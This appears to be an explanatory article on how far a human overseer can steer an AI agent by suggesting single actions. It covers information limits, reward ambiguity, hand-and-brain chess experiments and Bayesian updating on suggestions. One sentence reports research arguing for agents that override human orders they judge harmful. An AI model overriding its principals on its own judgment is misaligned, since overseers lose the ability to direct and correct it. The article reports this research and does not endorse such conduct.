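# Steering an AI by suggesting actions instead of giving instructions: how much a human can convey

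## What it means to steer an agent by suggesting actions

An action suggestion is a signal from a person naming one action an agent could take next. The agent may follow it, ignore it, or try to work out why the person sent it. Suppose a robot is chasing a target across a grid. The robot knows its own position but sees the target only when they are in the same cell. Based on what it has observed so far, its best move is north. A person who can see the whole grid, but can communicate with the robot only through a panel with a button for each of its actions, presses "west".

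In *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022) simulated a robot that treats a person's suggestion of "west" as evidence about the target's position. The robot updates its estimate of where the target is, and its own calculation then favours going west. A robot that simply obeys goes one cell west and may then turn north again, because its estimate hasn't changed, while a robot that ignores the suggestion makes no use of what the person knows. Asmar and Kochenderfer took the idea from aviation. Suppose a pilot flying low knows of another aircraft to the left, and an air traffic controller recommends a left turn. The advice looks wrong, so the pilot considers what could make it right, such as high terrain ahead. In the United States, many of the controllers' services work this way, as suggestions that leave the decision with the pilot.

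### What a person can send

People influence agents in other ways too, and the method affects what an overseer (a person who watches an agent and tries to influence what it does) can achieve.

| What the human sends | Example | May the agent refuse? | Steps it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action suggestion | "West", to a robot about to go north | Yes | The next one |
| Correction of an action under way | A push on a moving robot arm | Not the push, but it may draw no lesson from it | The present one, or one just past |
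| The human's own move in a joint task | Lifting one end of a table | There is nothing to refuse, though it may fail to respond | The present one |
| Approval or veto | "Reject", before a payment goes out | Not if the software enforces the decision | One pending action |
| Instruction | "Always ask before you delete a file" | Only if its designers allow refusal | The present one, or any that meets the stated condition |
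| Description | "Blue mushrooms are poisonous" | There is no order to refuse, though it may disbelieve the claim | Every later one on which the fact bears |

Researchers have not settled on names for these signals. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, call a suggestion of a single action a "contextual instruction". Part of its meaning comes from the situation in which the person sends it, so "west" may be bad advice if it arrives one step late. Najar and Chetouani also distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. A correction is feedback in this sense. It implies that the agent's action was wrong and supplies a better one.

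When a person pushes a robot arm off its course, the robot still has to decide how to complete the movement. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a method in which the robot looks for a path close to its original one that passes through the point to which the person pushed it, so a push at one moment also changes the nearby parts of the path. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents a tool that allows something similar with coding agents. Users can annotate a single step, go back to any earlier action and continue differently from there, or correct the finished result. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) describes a case between suggestion and correction, using robot models that turn images and text into motor commands one token at a time. The person's input enters that stream as action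 tokens, so it edits the model's output directly.

A human can act in a joint task without addressing the agent. Someone who lifts one end of a table changes the situation, and a robot at the other end can respond to the change, to the intention behind it, or to both. Demonstrations are similar in that the teacher carries out the task. Najar and Chetouani use this feature to distinguish demonstration from advice.

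An agent may need different degrees of approval for different actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent searches the web without asking, announces a medium-risk action and gives the user perhaps 30 seconds to cancel it, and waits for the user to approve, reject or modify an irreversible action. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and language-model agents working together, groups approval, veto, override and takeover into one channel called control, because they all affect the execution of an action. It counts comments on a draft or plan as feedback, and answers to the agent's questions as clarification.

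Humans give instructions and descriptions in sentences. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) defines an instruction as a partial policy, which fixes what to do in some situations and leaves the rest open. A description gives the agent information about what has value, and the agent works out its actions from that. Instructions vary widely in how much behavior they govern. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), a simulated society of language-model agents, a user can set a strategic goal that holds over many cycles of planning, or send a short command to buy a commodity or to sleep.

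Designers decide whether an agent may refuse an instruction. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues for agents that override an order when following it would lead to harm or failure. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), which models refusal as a game between a human leader and an agent that follows, adopts a condition from earlier research that an agent must be able to understand and obey directives before it can override them selectively. Refusal is less of a problem with suggestions, because a suggestion by definition leaves the agent free to decline.

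The table's answers about timing cover only the literal content of a signal. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches a robot off in a panic could have done nothing instead. The robot can therefore infer that whatever it was about to do was very bad, and avoid doing it in future. Similarly, a suggested action literally covers one step, and can affect later steps only if the agent infers something more from it.

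### Policy, belief and bits

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action from what it has observed. In the simplest case, the agent sees the full state of the world, and the policy gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*, written π(*s*, *a*) = Pr(*a* | *s*). The robot on the grid cannot use such a rule because it does not know where the target is. Its world is partially observable, meaning that its observations depend on the state but do not fully reveal it. The robot therefore keeps a belief, here a probability for every cell where the target might be, and revises it after each move. Its policy maps beliefs to actions. The person watching also wants the target caught, but has different observations and so a different belief.

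A suggestion can change only the agent's next action, or it can change the agent's belief and, through it, many later actions.

Information theory supplies the units for measuring such a change. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Entropy extends the measure to any set of possibilities with probabilities *p*(*x*):

H(X) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, since its outcome is easier to guess. If the target is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west, the entropy is 2 bits, as much as in two fair tosses. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one thing, Y, reduces on average the uncertainty about another, X:

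I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose a person presses one of four buttons to indicate a target's direction, and all four directions are equally likely. If the person is always right, each press conveys the full 2 bits. If the person is right 70% of the time and errs evenly among the other three directions, about 1.36 bits of uncertainty remain, so each press conveys about 0.64 bits, less than a third as much. A person who always presses "west" conveys nothing about the target's direction.

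Mutual information is always about a particular thing. For example, a button press may carry 2 bits about the target's direction and none about why anyone wants the target caught. A channel's bandwidth is therefore the information it delivers, per action or per second, about what the sender wants to convey.

### Three fields that study influence through actions

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenge AI researchers to build an agent that works well with teammates it has never met, a problem they call ad hoc teamwork. Their opening example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where strangers without a common language must quickly decide who calls an ambulance and who gives first aid. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) write that the field assumes the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its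 teammates beforehand, cannot change how they work, and shares a common objective with them. The agent knows the task and may have a rough idea of what its teammates are like. It mostly adapts to them, but it can also lead. In one early model, a well-informed teacher chooses actions partly to show their results to a less informed learner, whose fixed habits the teacher cannot change. To measure success, Stone and colleagues propose drawing a competent team at random, replacing one member with the agent under test, and recording the team's score over many such draws.

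Zero-shot coordination grew out of a defect in self-play, the usual way of training cooperative agents. In self-play an agent trains with copies of itself, and the copies learn arbitrary conventions that work only among themselves. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that swerve to avoid a collision. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked what learning algorithm independent designers should agree on so that their agents cooperate when they first meet. The designers share the algorithm and the rules of the task, but they have no common names for the actions, and their agents don't practice together. Neither agent leads, and each has to make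 its moves intelligible to the other.

Researchers measure zero-shot coordination by the cross-play score, which is the average result when agents from separate training runs play together. If agents score much higher in self-play, they are relying on private conventions, in which an action has a meaning only for partners who trained together. Most researchers vary only the random seed between runs, which is a weak substitute for having different designers write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this substitute for one algorithm in one game in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*. Pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85, so varying only the seed was adequate in that case. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) used ratings of fluency and trust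 as well as scores in its study of 119 human participants.

A lever game shows the difference between ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination. Two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Treutlein and colleagues explain that the best ad hoc teammate for a population of self-play agents picks at random among the nine, because each of those agents has settled on one of them and the teammate cannot tell which. Players designed for zero-shot coordination both pull the tenth lever because it is the only one that stands out.

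Shared autonomy comes from robotics, where one of the partners is always a human. In direct teleoperation, a person's input maps straight onto the robot's motion, so the person does all the work of control. A shared-autonomy robot instead combines the input with its own plan. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, divide the job into predicting what the user wants and arbitrating between the prediction and the input. The human leads, though sometimes with very unreliable input. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review systems that read noisy electrical signals from muscles or the brain. The robot typically starts with a set of candidate goals, such as the objects on a table, and a model of how people move towards each. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) assumes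 that users act as if the robot will not help. Researchers count a system as successful if people finish their tasks with less time and effort and like the help. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) also measures how often the robot's inferred goal matches the user's and how many corrective inputs the user has to make, both of which bear directly on influence.

### The overseer as the better-informed partner

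We can apply these results to the oversight of AI by treating the human as the better-informed partner and the AI as the partner to be influenced. The human may be better informed about only one thing, such as where the target is or what the task is for.

Shared autonomy already fits this description, since the user knows the goal and the robot does not. Ad hoc teamwork fits too when the human acts as the teacher, although its designer programs the teacher and must accept the learner as it is, whereas AI developers can train the learner but must accept people as they are. The definition of zero-shot coordination includes no better-informed partner, but research on it shows what two partners can assume when they have agreed on almost nothing.

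All three fields are least comparable to overseeing an AI agent when it comes to motives. They mostly assume that the partners want the same outcome, or at least have no private aims that conflict with it. An overseer may have to correct an agent without knowing whether that assumption holds.

How far an overseer can steer an agent by suggesting actions depends on how much information the agent receives, both from each suggestion and over a whole task. It also depends on which meanings the two must have agreed on beforehand for a suggestion to mean more than "do this now", and on how much of the influence remains when they have never worked together.

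## How much information a suggested action carries

Even a person who knows everything about the task cannot get more than 2 bits through the four-button panel in one press, because it has only four signals. More generally, let G be what the person wants to convey, such as a goal, and let S be the suggestion, chosen from A possible actions. Then

I(G; S) = H(S) − H(S | G) ≤ H(S) ≤ log₂ A

The earlier definition started from the uncertainty about the goal, and this formula starts from the uncertainty about the suggestion, but both give the same mutual information. The first inequality holds because H(S | G) cannot be negative. H(S) is at most log₂ A, which it reaches when all A suggestions are equally likely.

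This ceiling rises by only one bit each time the number of actions doubles, so one suggestion to an agent with 1,000 possible next actions can carry just under 10 bits at most. If the person can also stay silent, silence counts as a fifth signal on the four-button panel and raises its ceiling to 2.32 bits per step. Real suggestions usually carry less than the ceiling because people use some buttons more than others and sometimes press the wrong one. They also press buttons for reasons unrelated to the goal. For example, someone who sends a robot north to get it around a wall may reveal a lot about the wall but nothing about where the robot should end up.

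### Eight goals and four directions

Suppose a person wants a robot to go to one of eight equally likely places. The robot's uncertainty about which one is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Four of the places are to its left, two are ahead, one is to its right and one is behind. The person presses the button for the direction of the goal.

| Suggestion | Goals in that direction | Probability | Uncertainty removed | Uncertainty left | Chance the goal lies there if one press in five is random |
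|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 94% |
| Ahead | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 85% |
| Right | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0 | 71% |
| Behind | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0 | 71% |

If the person never errs, "right" identifies the goal and "left" narrows it to four candidates. Weighted by how often each suggestion occurs, a suggestion carries an average of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, which leaves 1.25 of the original 3 bits of uncertainty about the goal. The average is below the panel's maximum of 2 bits because half of the presses are "left".

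If one press in five is a random draw from the four buttons, the person presses the correct button 85% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time, since a random draw is correct a quarter of the time. The entropy of the suggestion rises slightly, to 1.84 bits, but 0.85 bits of that is noise, which leaves about 0.99 bits of information about the goal. Wrong presses make up only 15% of the total but remove 43% of the information. The rarer suggestions become the least reliable. For example, when the robot receives "right", there is a 29% chance that the goal lies somewhere else.

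A noisy channel's capacity is the most information it can deliver. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) defines it as the largest mutual information between the messages that go in and those that come out. For this panel the capacity is 2 − 0.85 = 1.15 bits per press, and the person could reach it only by using all four buttons equally often. One way would be to assign two of the eight places to each button, regardless of their direction. The "left" button would then no longer mean left, and the robot would have to know the code beforehand.

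Le Treust and Tomala calculate how much influence such a code can give its sender. In their example, a firm wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Half the projects are good. The investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if they believe it is good with a probability of at least 7/8. With one message per project, the firm can get 4/7 of its projects approved, or about 57%. With half as many messages, all used on half of the projects, the share falls to 2/7. Sending one message for each pair of projects raises it to 1/3, and making each message depend on a large number of projects brings it close to 52%, so the firm recovers most of its influence. But the investors know the firm's scheme in advance, while a person who presses "left" because the goal is on the left has no such scheme.

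### Why later suggestions often add little

Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one item among about a million, because each answer halves the remaining possibilities. Suggested actions rarely divide the possibilities so evenly. The information from a series of suggestions adds up as follows:

I(G; S₁, …, Sₙ) = I(G; S₁) + I(G; S₂ | S₁) + … ≤ H(G)

Each term measures only the information a suggestion adds to the earlier ones, and the total cannot exceed the robot's initial uncertainty.

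Suppose that the robot's four left-hand goals lie at the far end of one corridor, which runs for three steps and then forks, and that each branch forks again. A person who makes no mistakes presses "left" and then "ahead" twice. The first press gives the robot 1 bit. The next two give it no information, because all four goals require the same moves. The press at each fork gives it another bit. The five presses therefore convey 3 bits, an average of 0.6 per press, although the panel could in principle convey 2 bits per press. The person knows from the start which branches the robot should take, but can't convey this until the robot reaches each fork, because the panel has no button for a later turn.

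Repetition is more useful when the person makes mistakes. After one noisy "left", the robot can be 94% sure that the goal lies down the corridor. If the person then presses "ahead" instead of calling it back, its confidence rises above 99%, provided that errors on the two presses are independent. A person who has misread the map will make the same mistake at every press, so more presses won't reveal it.

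The same reasoning explains why an expected suggestion carries little information. *Interactive Inference* (2025), a theory of how people and computers exchange information, uses Shannon's measure of the information in a single message, −log₂ P, where P is the message's probability. If the robot gives a 95% probability to the person pressing "left", that press carries 0.07 bits, while a press with a 1% probability carries 6.6 bits. English text also carries little information per character because readers can usually guess what comes next. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts its entropy at about 1 bit per character, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely.

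Surprising suggestions are therefore more valuable, but they are also more likely to be slips. If the robot assigns only a 1% probability to the goal being on its right and the person presses "right", that probability rises to just 15% at the error rate above. A robot that accounts for the person's errors will mostly keep to its plan, and the person will have to press again.

### What repetition cannot settle

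So far the robot has had a list of eight possible goals. Often an agent has no such list and must work out what the person values. Researchers represent what the person values as a reward function, which gives a number R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′*. The agent tries to collect the largest total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number slightly below 1. An agent that learns from suggestions tries to find the reward function behind them, but many different reward functions can fit the same suggestions.

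Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, determined exactly how many. Suppose an agent has seen every optimal action in every state. A reward function R₂ fits this evidence as well as the true one, R₁, if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every state *s* and action *a*,

E[R₂(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΨ(*s′*)] ≤ Ψ(*s*)

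with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. E stands for the average over the states that might follow, and Ψ(*s*) is the best total that the agent can expect from *s* under R₂. The condition fixes which actions come out on top. It leaves open how far the others fall short.

A cleaning robot stands between a kitchen and a nursery where a baby is asleep. It can clean either room, which ends its task, or wait. Under one reward function, cleaning the kitchen is worth 10, waiting 0 and cleaning the nursery −100. Under another, cleaning the nursery is worth 9 and the rest is the same. The kitchen is the best choice under both, so a person who always suggests the best action will always say "kitchen", and the robot can't learn which function is right however many times it hears this. (With γ = 0.9 and Ψ = 10 where the robot stands, the second function meets the condition,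 since the kitchen gives exactly 10, the nursery 9, and waiting 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.) If someone then locks the kitchen, the robot's best action is to wait under the first function and to clean the nursery under the second.

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. Under the noisy-rational model, the probability that a person picks an action grows exponentially with its value. In one version with moderate noise, a person who thinks the nursery is worth 9 will say "nursery" about 37% as often as "kitchen", while a person who thinks it is worth −100 will practically never say it. The frequency of each mistake shows how bad that alternative is, but only if the robot knows how noisy the person is, since doubling both the rewards and the noise produces the same suggestions. Skalse and colleagues note that real demonstrations rarely fit this model perfectly.

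Even perfect knowledge of the noise leaves some freedom. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function compatible with a closely related type of noisy policy π\*:

R(*s*, *a*) = *f*(*s*) + λ log π\*(*a* | *s*) − γ E[*f*(*s′*)]

Here λ is the amount of noise and *f* can be any function of the state, so the evidence leaves one number undetermined for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that essentially nothing else is undetermined, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

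This remaining freedom is harmless for most purposes. For example, the reward could go up when the robot enters a hallway and down by a matching amount when it leaves. Researchers call this potential shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.

A more harmful kind of ambiguity arises when an action has uncertain results. Imagine a lift that stops at random on the first or the second floor. A person who suggests taking it may value the first floor at 10 and the second at 0, or the reverse. The suggestion would be the same either way, because it depends only on the average value of 5. Once a technician repairs the lift so that it always goes to the first floor, the ride is worth 10 in one case and nothing in the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's results differ between the environment where the agent learned and the one where it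 works, the data don't constrain the action's expected reward at all. This kind of ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the current state and the action, and not on the state that follows.

These theorems assume unlimited data, so an agent that has received only a few dozen suggestions knows even less. But most of the theorems concern a single fixed environment, and Skalse and colleagues expect data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. For example, if an overseer suggests "wait" on a day when the kitchen is locked, that rules out the reward function that would send the robot to the nursery. Asking people to compare longer stretches of behaviour also helps. Given unlimited comparisons, and if people's errors follow the noisy-rational pattern, these comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur.

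### Hand-and-brain chess

In hand-and-brain chess, two players share one side of the board. The brain names a type of piece, and the hand chooses a move with a piece of that type. Chess has six types of piece, so the brain can send at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits per move. In the starting position only pawns and knights can move, so the limit is 1 bit. The hand has to obey, so the brain's message is more binding than a suggestion, but it gives a better-informed partner an equally limited way to convey information.

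*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used the game to test whether a strong program could adapt to a weak partner. The hand was always Maia, a program that imitates human players, mostly in a version trained on the games of online players rated 1100, at about the 20th percentile of skill. The opposing team had the same hand, and its brain was Leela, a superhuman open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Each result comes from 1,000 to 10,000 games and counts a draw as half a win.

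| Brain paired with a Maia hand | How it chooses a piece type | Score against Leela and Maia |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Searches ahead using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations | 60% |
| Expector | Works out which moves Maia would make with each type and picks the type with the best average result | 55–56.5% |
| Attuned | Leela, retrained on 10,000 games between Leela–Maia teams | 55–56% |
| None | Maia chooses its own moves | 40% |
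| Maia | Names the type of piece it would move itself | 27.5% |

(The ranges reflect small differences between two of the paper's tables.)

Comparing a team with an unaided hand shows how much the suggestions convey. In ordinary chess, Maia scored nothing against Leela. When Leela could only name piece types for another Maia, their team beat the unaided Maia by just 60 to 40, so most of Leela's advantage did not get through.

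Hamade and colleagues also recorded the effect of each message. On about 59% of moves in the match against Tree's team, Leela named the type of piece its hand was already going to move, so the message changed nothing. On the other 41%, the hand had to reconsider, and it then found the move Leela had in mind only about half the time. Across the brains they tested, the team's chance of winning rose by 4 to 6 percentage points when the hand found the intended move and fell by 1 to 2 points when it chose another move with the same type of piece. A partial message such as "knight" can push a weak player off a decent move without leading it to the good one. A second Maia acting as brain did so much damage this way that its team scored well below a Maia playing alone.

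All three adapted brains beat Leela's team, even though Tree and Attuned won almost nothing against Leela in ordinary chess. Better communication explains only part of this. Expector improved its hand's moves by about 0.3 points on average, but Tree, the most successful, made its hand's moves slightly worse. Tree's messages matched what the hand would have played anyway 70% of the time, and much of its advantage came from steering games into positions where the other team made mistakes. Adaptation also depended on the partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the hand with a Maia trained on players rated 1900, the Attuned brain designed for the weaker version scored only 37.5%.

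In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 members of a chess club, rated from 400 to 2200, each played a full game with a Maia partner rated 1500 against a computer opponent of about their own strength. Before every move, they chose whether to be the brain or the hand. They won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. Nobody played without the partner, so the results do not show whether naming pieces helped.

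In interviews, some players said they chose to be the brain to restrict their partner. One wanted to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Another described the role as "double thinking", because it meant choosing a piece and then predicting what Maia would do with it. Players in the hand role had trouble reading Maia's intentions from a piece type alone, and one wondered whether there was "some deeper reasoning" behind a choice. Maia was trained to predict human moves, so there may have been none. On average, players rated their trust in their partner 3 out of 6 and their teamwork 2.4 out of 6. They chose the two roles about equally often, 558 moves as the brain and 609 as the hand, which suggests that neither role was clearly more comfortable.

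### How fast people can send signals

An overseer's influence also depends on how many signals they can produce per second. Zheng and Meister reviewed measurements from nearly a century of research and concluded that human behaviour in general conveys about 10 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pressing the key that matches one of several lights | about 5 |
| Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
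| Typing English | 10 |
| Professional StarCraft (a fast strategy game) | 10, or up to 17 at the height of a battle |
| Narrating an English presentation | 13 |
| Speech in 17 languages, mostly ignoring context | 39 |

The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that hitting a key slightly harder does not count, because it leaves the text unchanged. An advanced typist produces about ten characters a second, at roughly 1 bit each.

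The experiments with lights are closest to a panel of action buttons. Up to ten lamps flashed one at a time in random order, and participants pressed the key that matched each one. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so the rate stayed at about 5 bits per second regardless of the number of options. Choices that need more deliberation may be slower. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, where they varied both the uncertainty of what people saw and how long they saw it.

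The figures for speech differ because researchers count predictable words in different ways. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word was in its context and found that English conversation carries about 13 bits per second. The figure of 39 takes little account of context, so it includes much that a listener could have guessed. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), which compares human speech with animal communication, treats the two figures as measurements at different levels, sounds and words. The figure of 13 is more relevant to an overseer who wants to convey something new.

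According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit of 10 bits per second holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right about movement, someone who guides a robot arm by hand may convey more information than someone who presses buttons, although the extra information helps only if it relates to what the person wants the robot to do.

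Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, question whether there is a constant rate. They note that earlier evidence for one came from simple choices between a few options. When people followed a moving target, the rate at which they corrected their errors rose with the difficulty of the task. Zheng and Meister say that many of their numbers are reliable only to within a factor of 2, and they expect even a brain-computer interface to run at about 10 bits per second.

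These objections make little difference for buttons. At 5 bits per second, a person needs about 0.4 seconds to choose among four equally likely directions. If the robot takes one step every two seconds and accepts one suggestion per step, it receives at most 1 bit per second from a person who makes no errors, and about half a bit per second from the error-prone person in the example with eight goals. The panel and the robot's pace then limit the channel far more than the person does. The same person could produce about 65 bits in five seconds of ordinary speech. Not all of those bits would concern the goal, but sending as many with the four-button panel would take at least 33 presses.

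## How an agent can treat a suggestion as evidence

The robot that Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated handles a suggestion like a sensor reading. When a reading comes in, the robot predicts how the world may have changed since its last move, multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of getting that reading there, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. A suggestion *o* adds one more factor (∝ means "proportional to"):

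new belief in *s* ∝ Pr(*o* | *s*) × Pr(reading | *s*) × predicted belief in *s*

Pr(*o* | *s*), the probability that the person would suggest *o* if the true state were *s*, is hard to estimate because the robot has no model of this particular person. It can use its own policy instead. For each possible state, it can work out what it would do if it knew it was in that state. It then raises the probability of the states in which it would have chosen the suggested action and lowers the probability of the rest.

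Asmar and Kochenderfer turn this idea into numbers in two ways. Under the scaled-rational model, the person suggests the robot's own best action for the true state with probability τ, and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. With A actions in all,

Pr(*o* | *s*) = τ if *o* = π(*s*), and (1 − τ)/(A − 1) otherwise

The noisy-rational model also takes account of how costly each mistake would be:

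Pr(*o* | *s*) = exp(β Q(*s*, *o*)) / Σₐ exp(β Q(*s*, *a*))

Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. The rationality coefficient β describes how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the suggestions are random, and when β is large the person almost always names the best action.

### One update on a small grid

Suppose a robot stands in the centre of a 3 × 3 grid and a target sits still in one of four other cells. The robot can move in four directions or try to tag the target. It loses 1 point for each move, earns 10 for a successful tag, and loses 10 for a tag in the wrong cell. The robot estimates that the target is probably to the north and is about to go there when a person who can see the target suggests "west".

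| Target's cell | Belief before | Chance of "west", scaled-rational (τ = 0.8) | Belief after | Chance of "west", noisy-rational (β = 1) | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50% | 5% | 12.5% | 10% | 17% |
| Northwest | 20% | 5% | 5% | 44% | 31% |
| West | 20% | 80% | 80% | 71% | 49% |
| East | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 10% | 3% |

To get the noisy-rational figures, the robot needs the value of every action in every state. If the target is to the north, going north is worth 9 because it reaches the target, and going west is worth 7 because it leaves the robot two moves away. A person with β = 1 mistakenly suggests west about 10% of the time. If the target is to the northwest, north and west are both worth 8, so the person is equally likely to suggest either.

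West is the most likely cell under both models, so the robot goes west. The models differ on the northwest cell. Two moves are equally good there, and in this example the robot's policy chooses north. The scaled-rational model therefore counts "west" as a mistake and lowers the northwest's probability from 20% to 5%, while the noisy-rational model raises it to 31%. This matters if the robot finds the west cell empty. Under the noisy-rational model, the northwest then has a probability of about 60%. Under the scaled-rational model, the suggestion was equally unlikely for each of the three remaining cells, so it has no further effect and north is again the most likely. However, the scaled-rational model needs much less calculation, because the robot only has to know its best action in each state.

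### Fewer suggestions for nearly the same reward

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on two standard problems. In Tag, the robot chases a target that moves away from it 80% of the time and otherwise stays put. The rewards are the same as in the example above. In RockSample, the robot knows where several rocks are but not which are good. It earns 10 for sampling a good rock or leaving the grid, and loses 10 for sampling a bad rock. It can check a rock from a distance with an imperfect sensor. In the version called RockSample(8,4,10,−1), four rocks lie near the corners of an 8 × 8 grid, and the robot loses 1 for each check. The suggester was a program that knew the true state and recommended the action the robot's own policy would choose in that state.

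| Robot | Tag: reward | Tag: suggestions | RockSample: reward | RockSample: suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets no suggestions | −10.7 | – | 10.1 | – |
| Knows the true state | −1.7 | – | 16.7 | – |
| Obeys every suggestion | −1.6 | 3.7 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
| Obeys half of them | −6.8 | 15.2 | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| Updates its belief, scaled-rational, τ = 0.99 | −1.8 | 3.1 | 16.4 | 2.8 |
| Updates its belief, scaled-rational, τ = 0.5 | −3.6 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 3.2 |
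| Updates its belief, noisy-rational, β = 5 | −1.8 | 3.2 | 16.4 | 4.6 |

The counts include only suggestions that differed from what the robot was about to do. When the suggester is all-knowing, a robot that obeys already does as well as one that knows the state, so updating its beliefs can only reduce the number of suggestions. It reduces them by about a sixth in Tag and two thirds in RockSample. The difference is probably because the target in Tag keeps moving, so what the robot learned soon goes out of date, while a good rock in RockSample stays good. There are also only 4 bits of uncertainty about the four rocks, and a few surprising suggestions can remove most of it. In a RockSample problem with eight rocks and free checks, updating cut the number of suggestions from 15.3 to 6.4, while the reward fell only from 28.5 to 27.4.

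Doubting suggestions hurts a robot's performance much less if the robot uses them to update its belief than if it simply obeys some of them. In Tag, a robot that obeys half the suggestions needs 15.2 suggestions and scores −6.8. A robot that updates its belief on the assumption that half the suggestions are random needs 3.9 and scores −3.6, because even a suggestion it doesn't follow at once shifts its belief.

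These counts would matter most to an overseer who speaks up only when the robot is about to go wrong, which requires knowing the robot's next move. The simulated robots also learned nothing from suggestions that agreed with their plans, though such suggestions can be informative. In the 3 × 3 example, "north" would have raised the probability of the north cell from 50% to 75% under the noisy-rational model. Asmar and Kochenderfer found that using agreeing suggestions made a negligible difference in their two problems, but they expect it to be critical in others.

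Further experiments made the suggestions less reliable. When some of the messages in Tag went missing, the updating robots scored higher than the obedient one and needed fewer suggestions per step. When some suggestions were replaced with random actions, the obedient robot did badly, but the updating robots still beat a robot that received no suggestions, even when more than half of theirs were random. In another test on the four-rock problem, the suggester initially assigned only 75% probability to each rock's true quality. The obedient robot scored 13.7, and the updating robot scored 14.6 because it weighed the suggestions against its own belief.

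### Discarding beliefs that a partner cannot hold

A suggester who is unsure about a rock may suggest checking it. A robot that knew the state would never check, so the scaled-rational model gives this suggestion the same low probability in every state. The robot therefore learns nothing from the suggestion, even though it shows that the suggester doesn't know about the rock either.

In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2024) have agents infer each other's beliefs from the actions they suggest. Teammates who see different things send each other only suggested joint actions, which name a move for every member of the team. Suppose two robots start with the same belief, and after every move robot B receives one of three possible observations that robot A cannot see. Robot A lists the beliefs that B might now hold, one for each observation.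 A knows B's policy, so it can work out which joint action B would suggest under each belief. When B's suggestion arrives, A discards every belief that would have led to a different suggestion. Without this step, the list would triple at every move and reach 243 beliefs after five moves. If each suggestion fits only one of the three observations, one belief remains each time.

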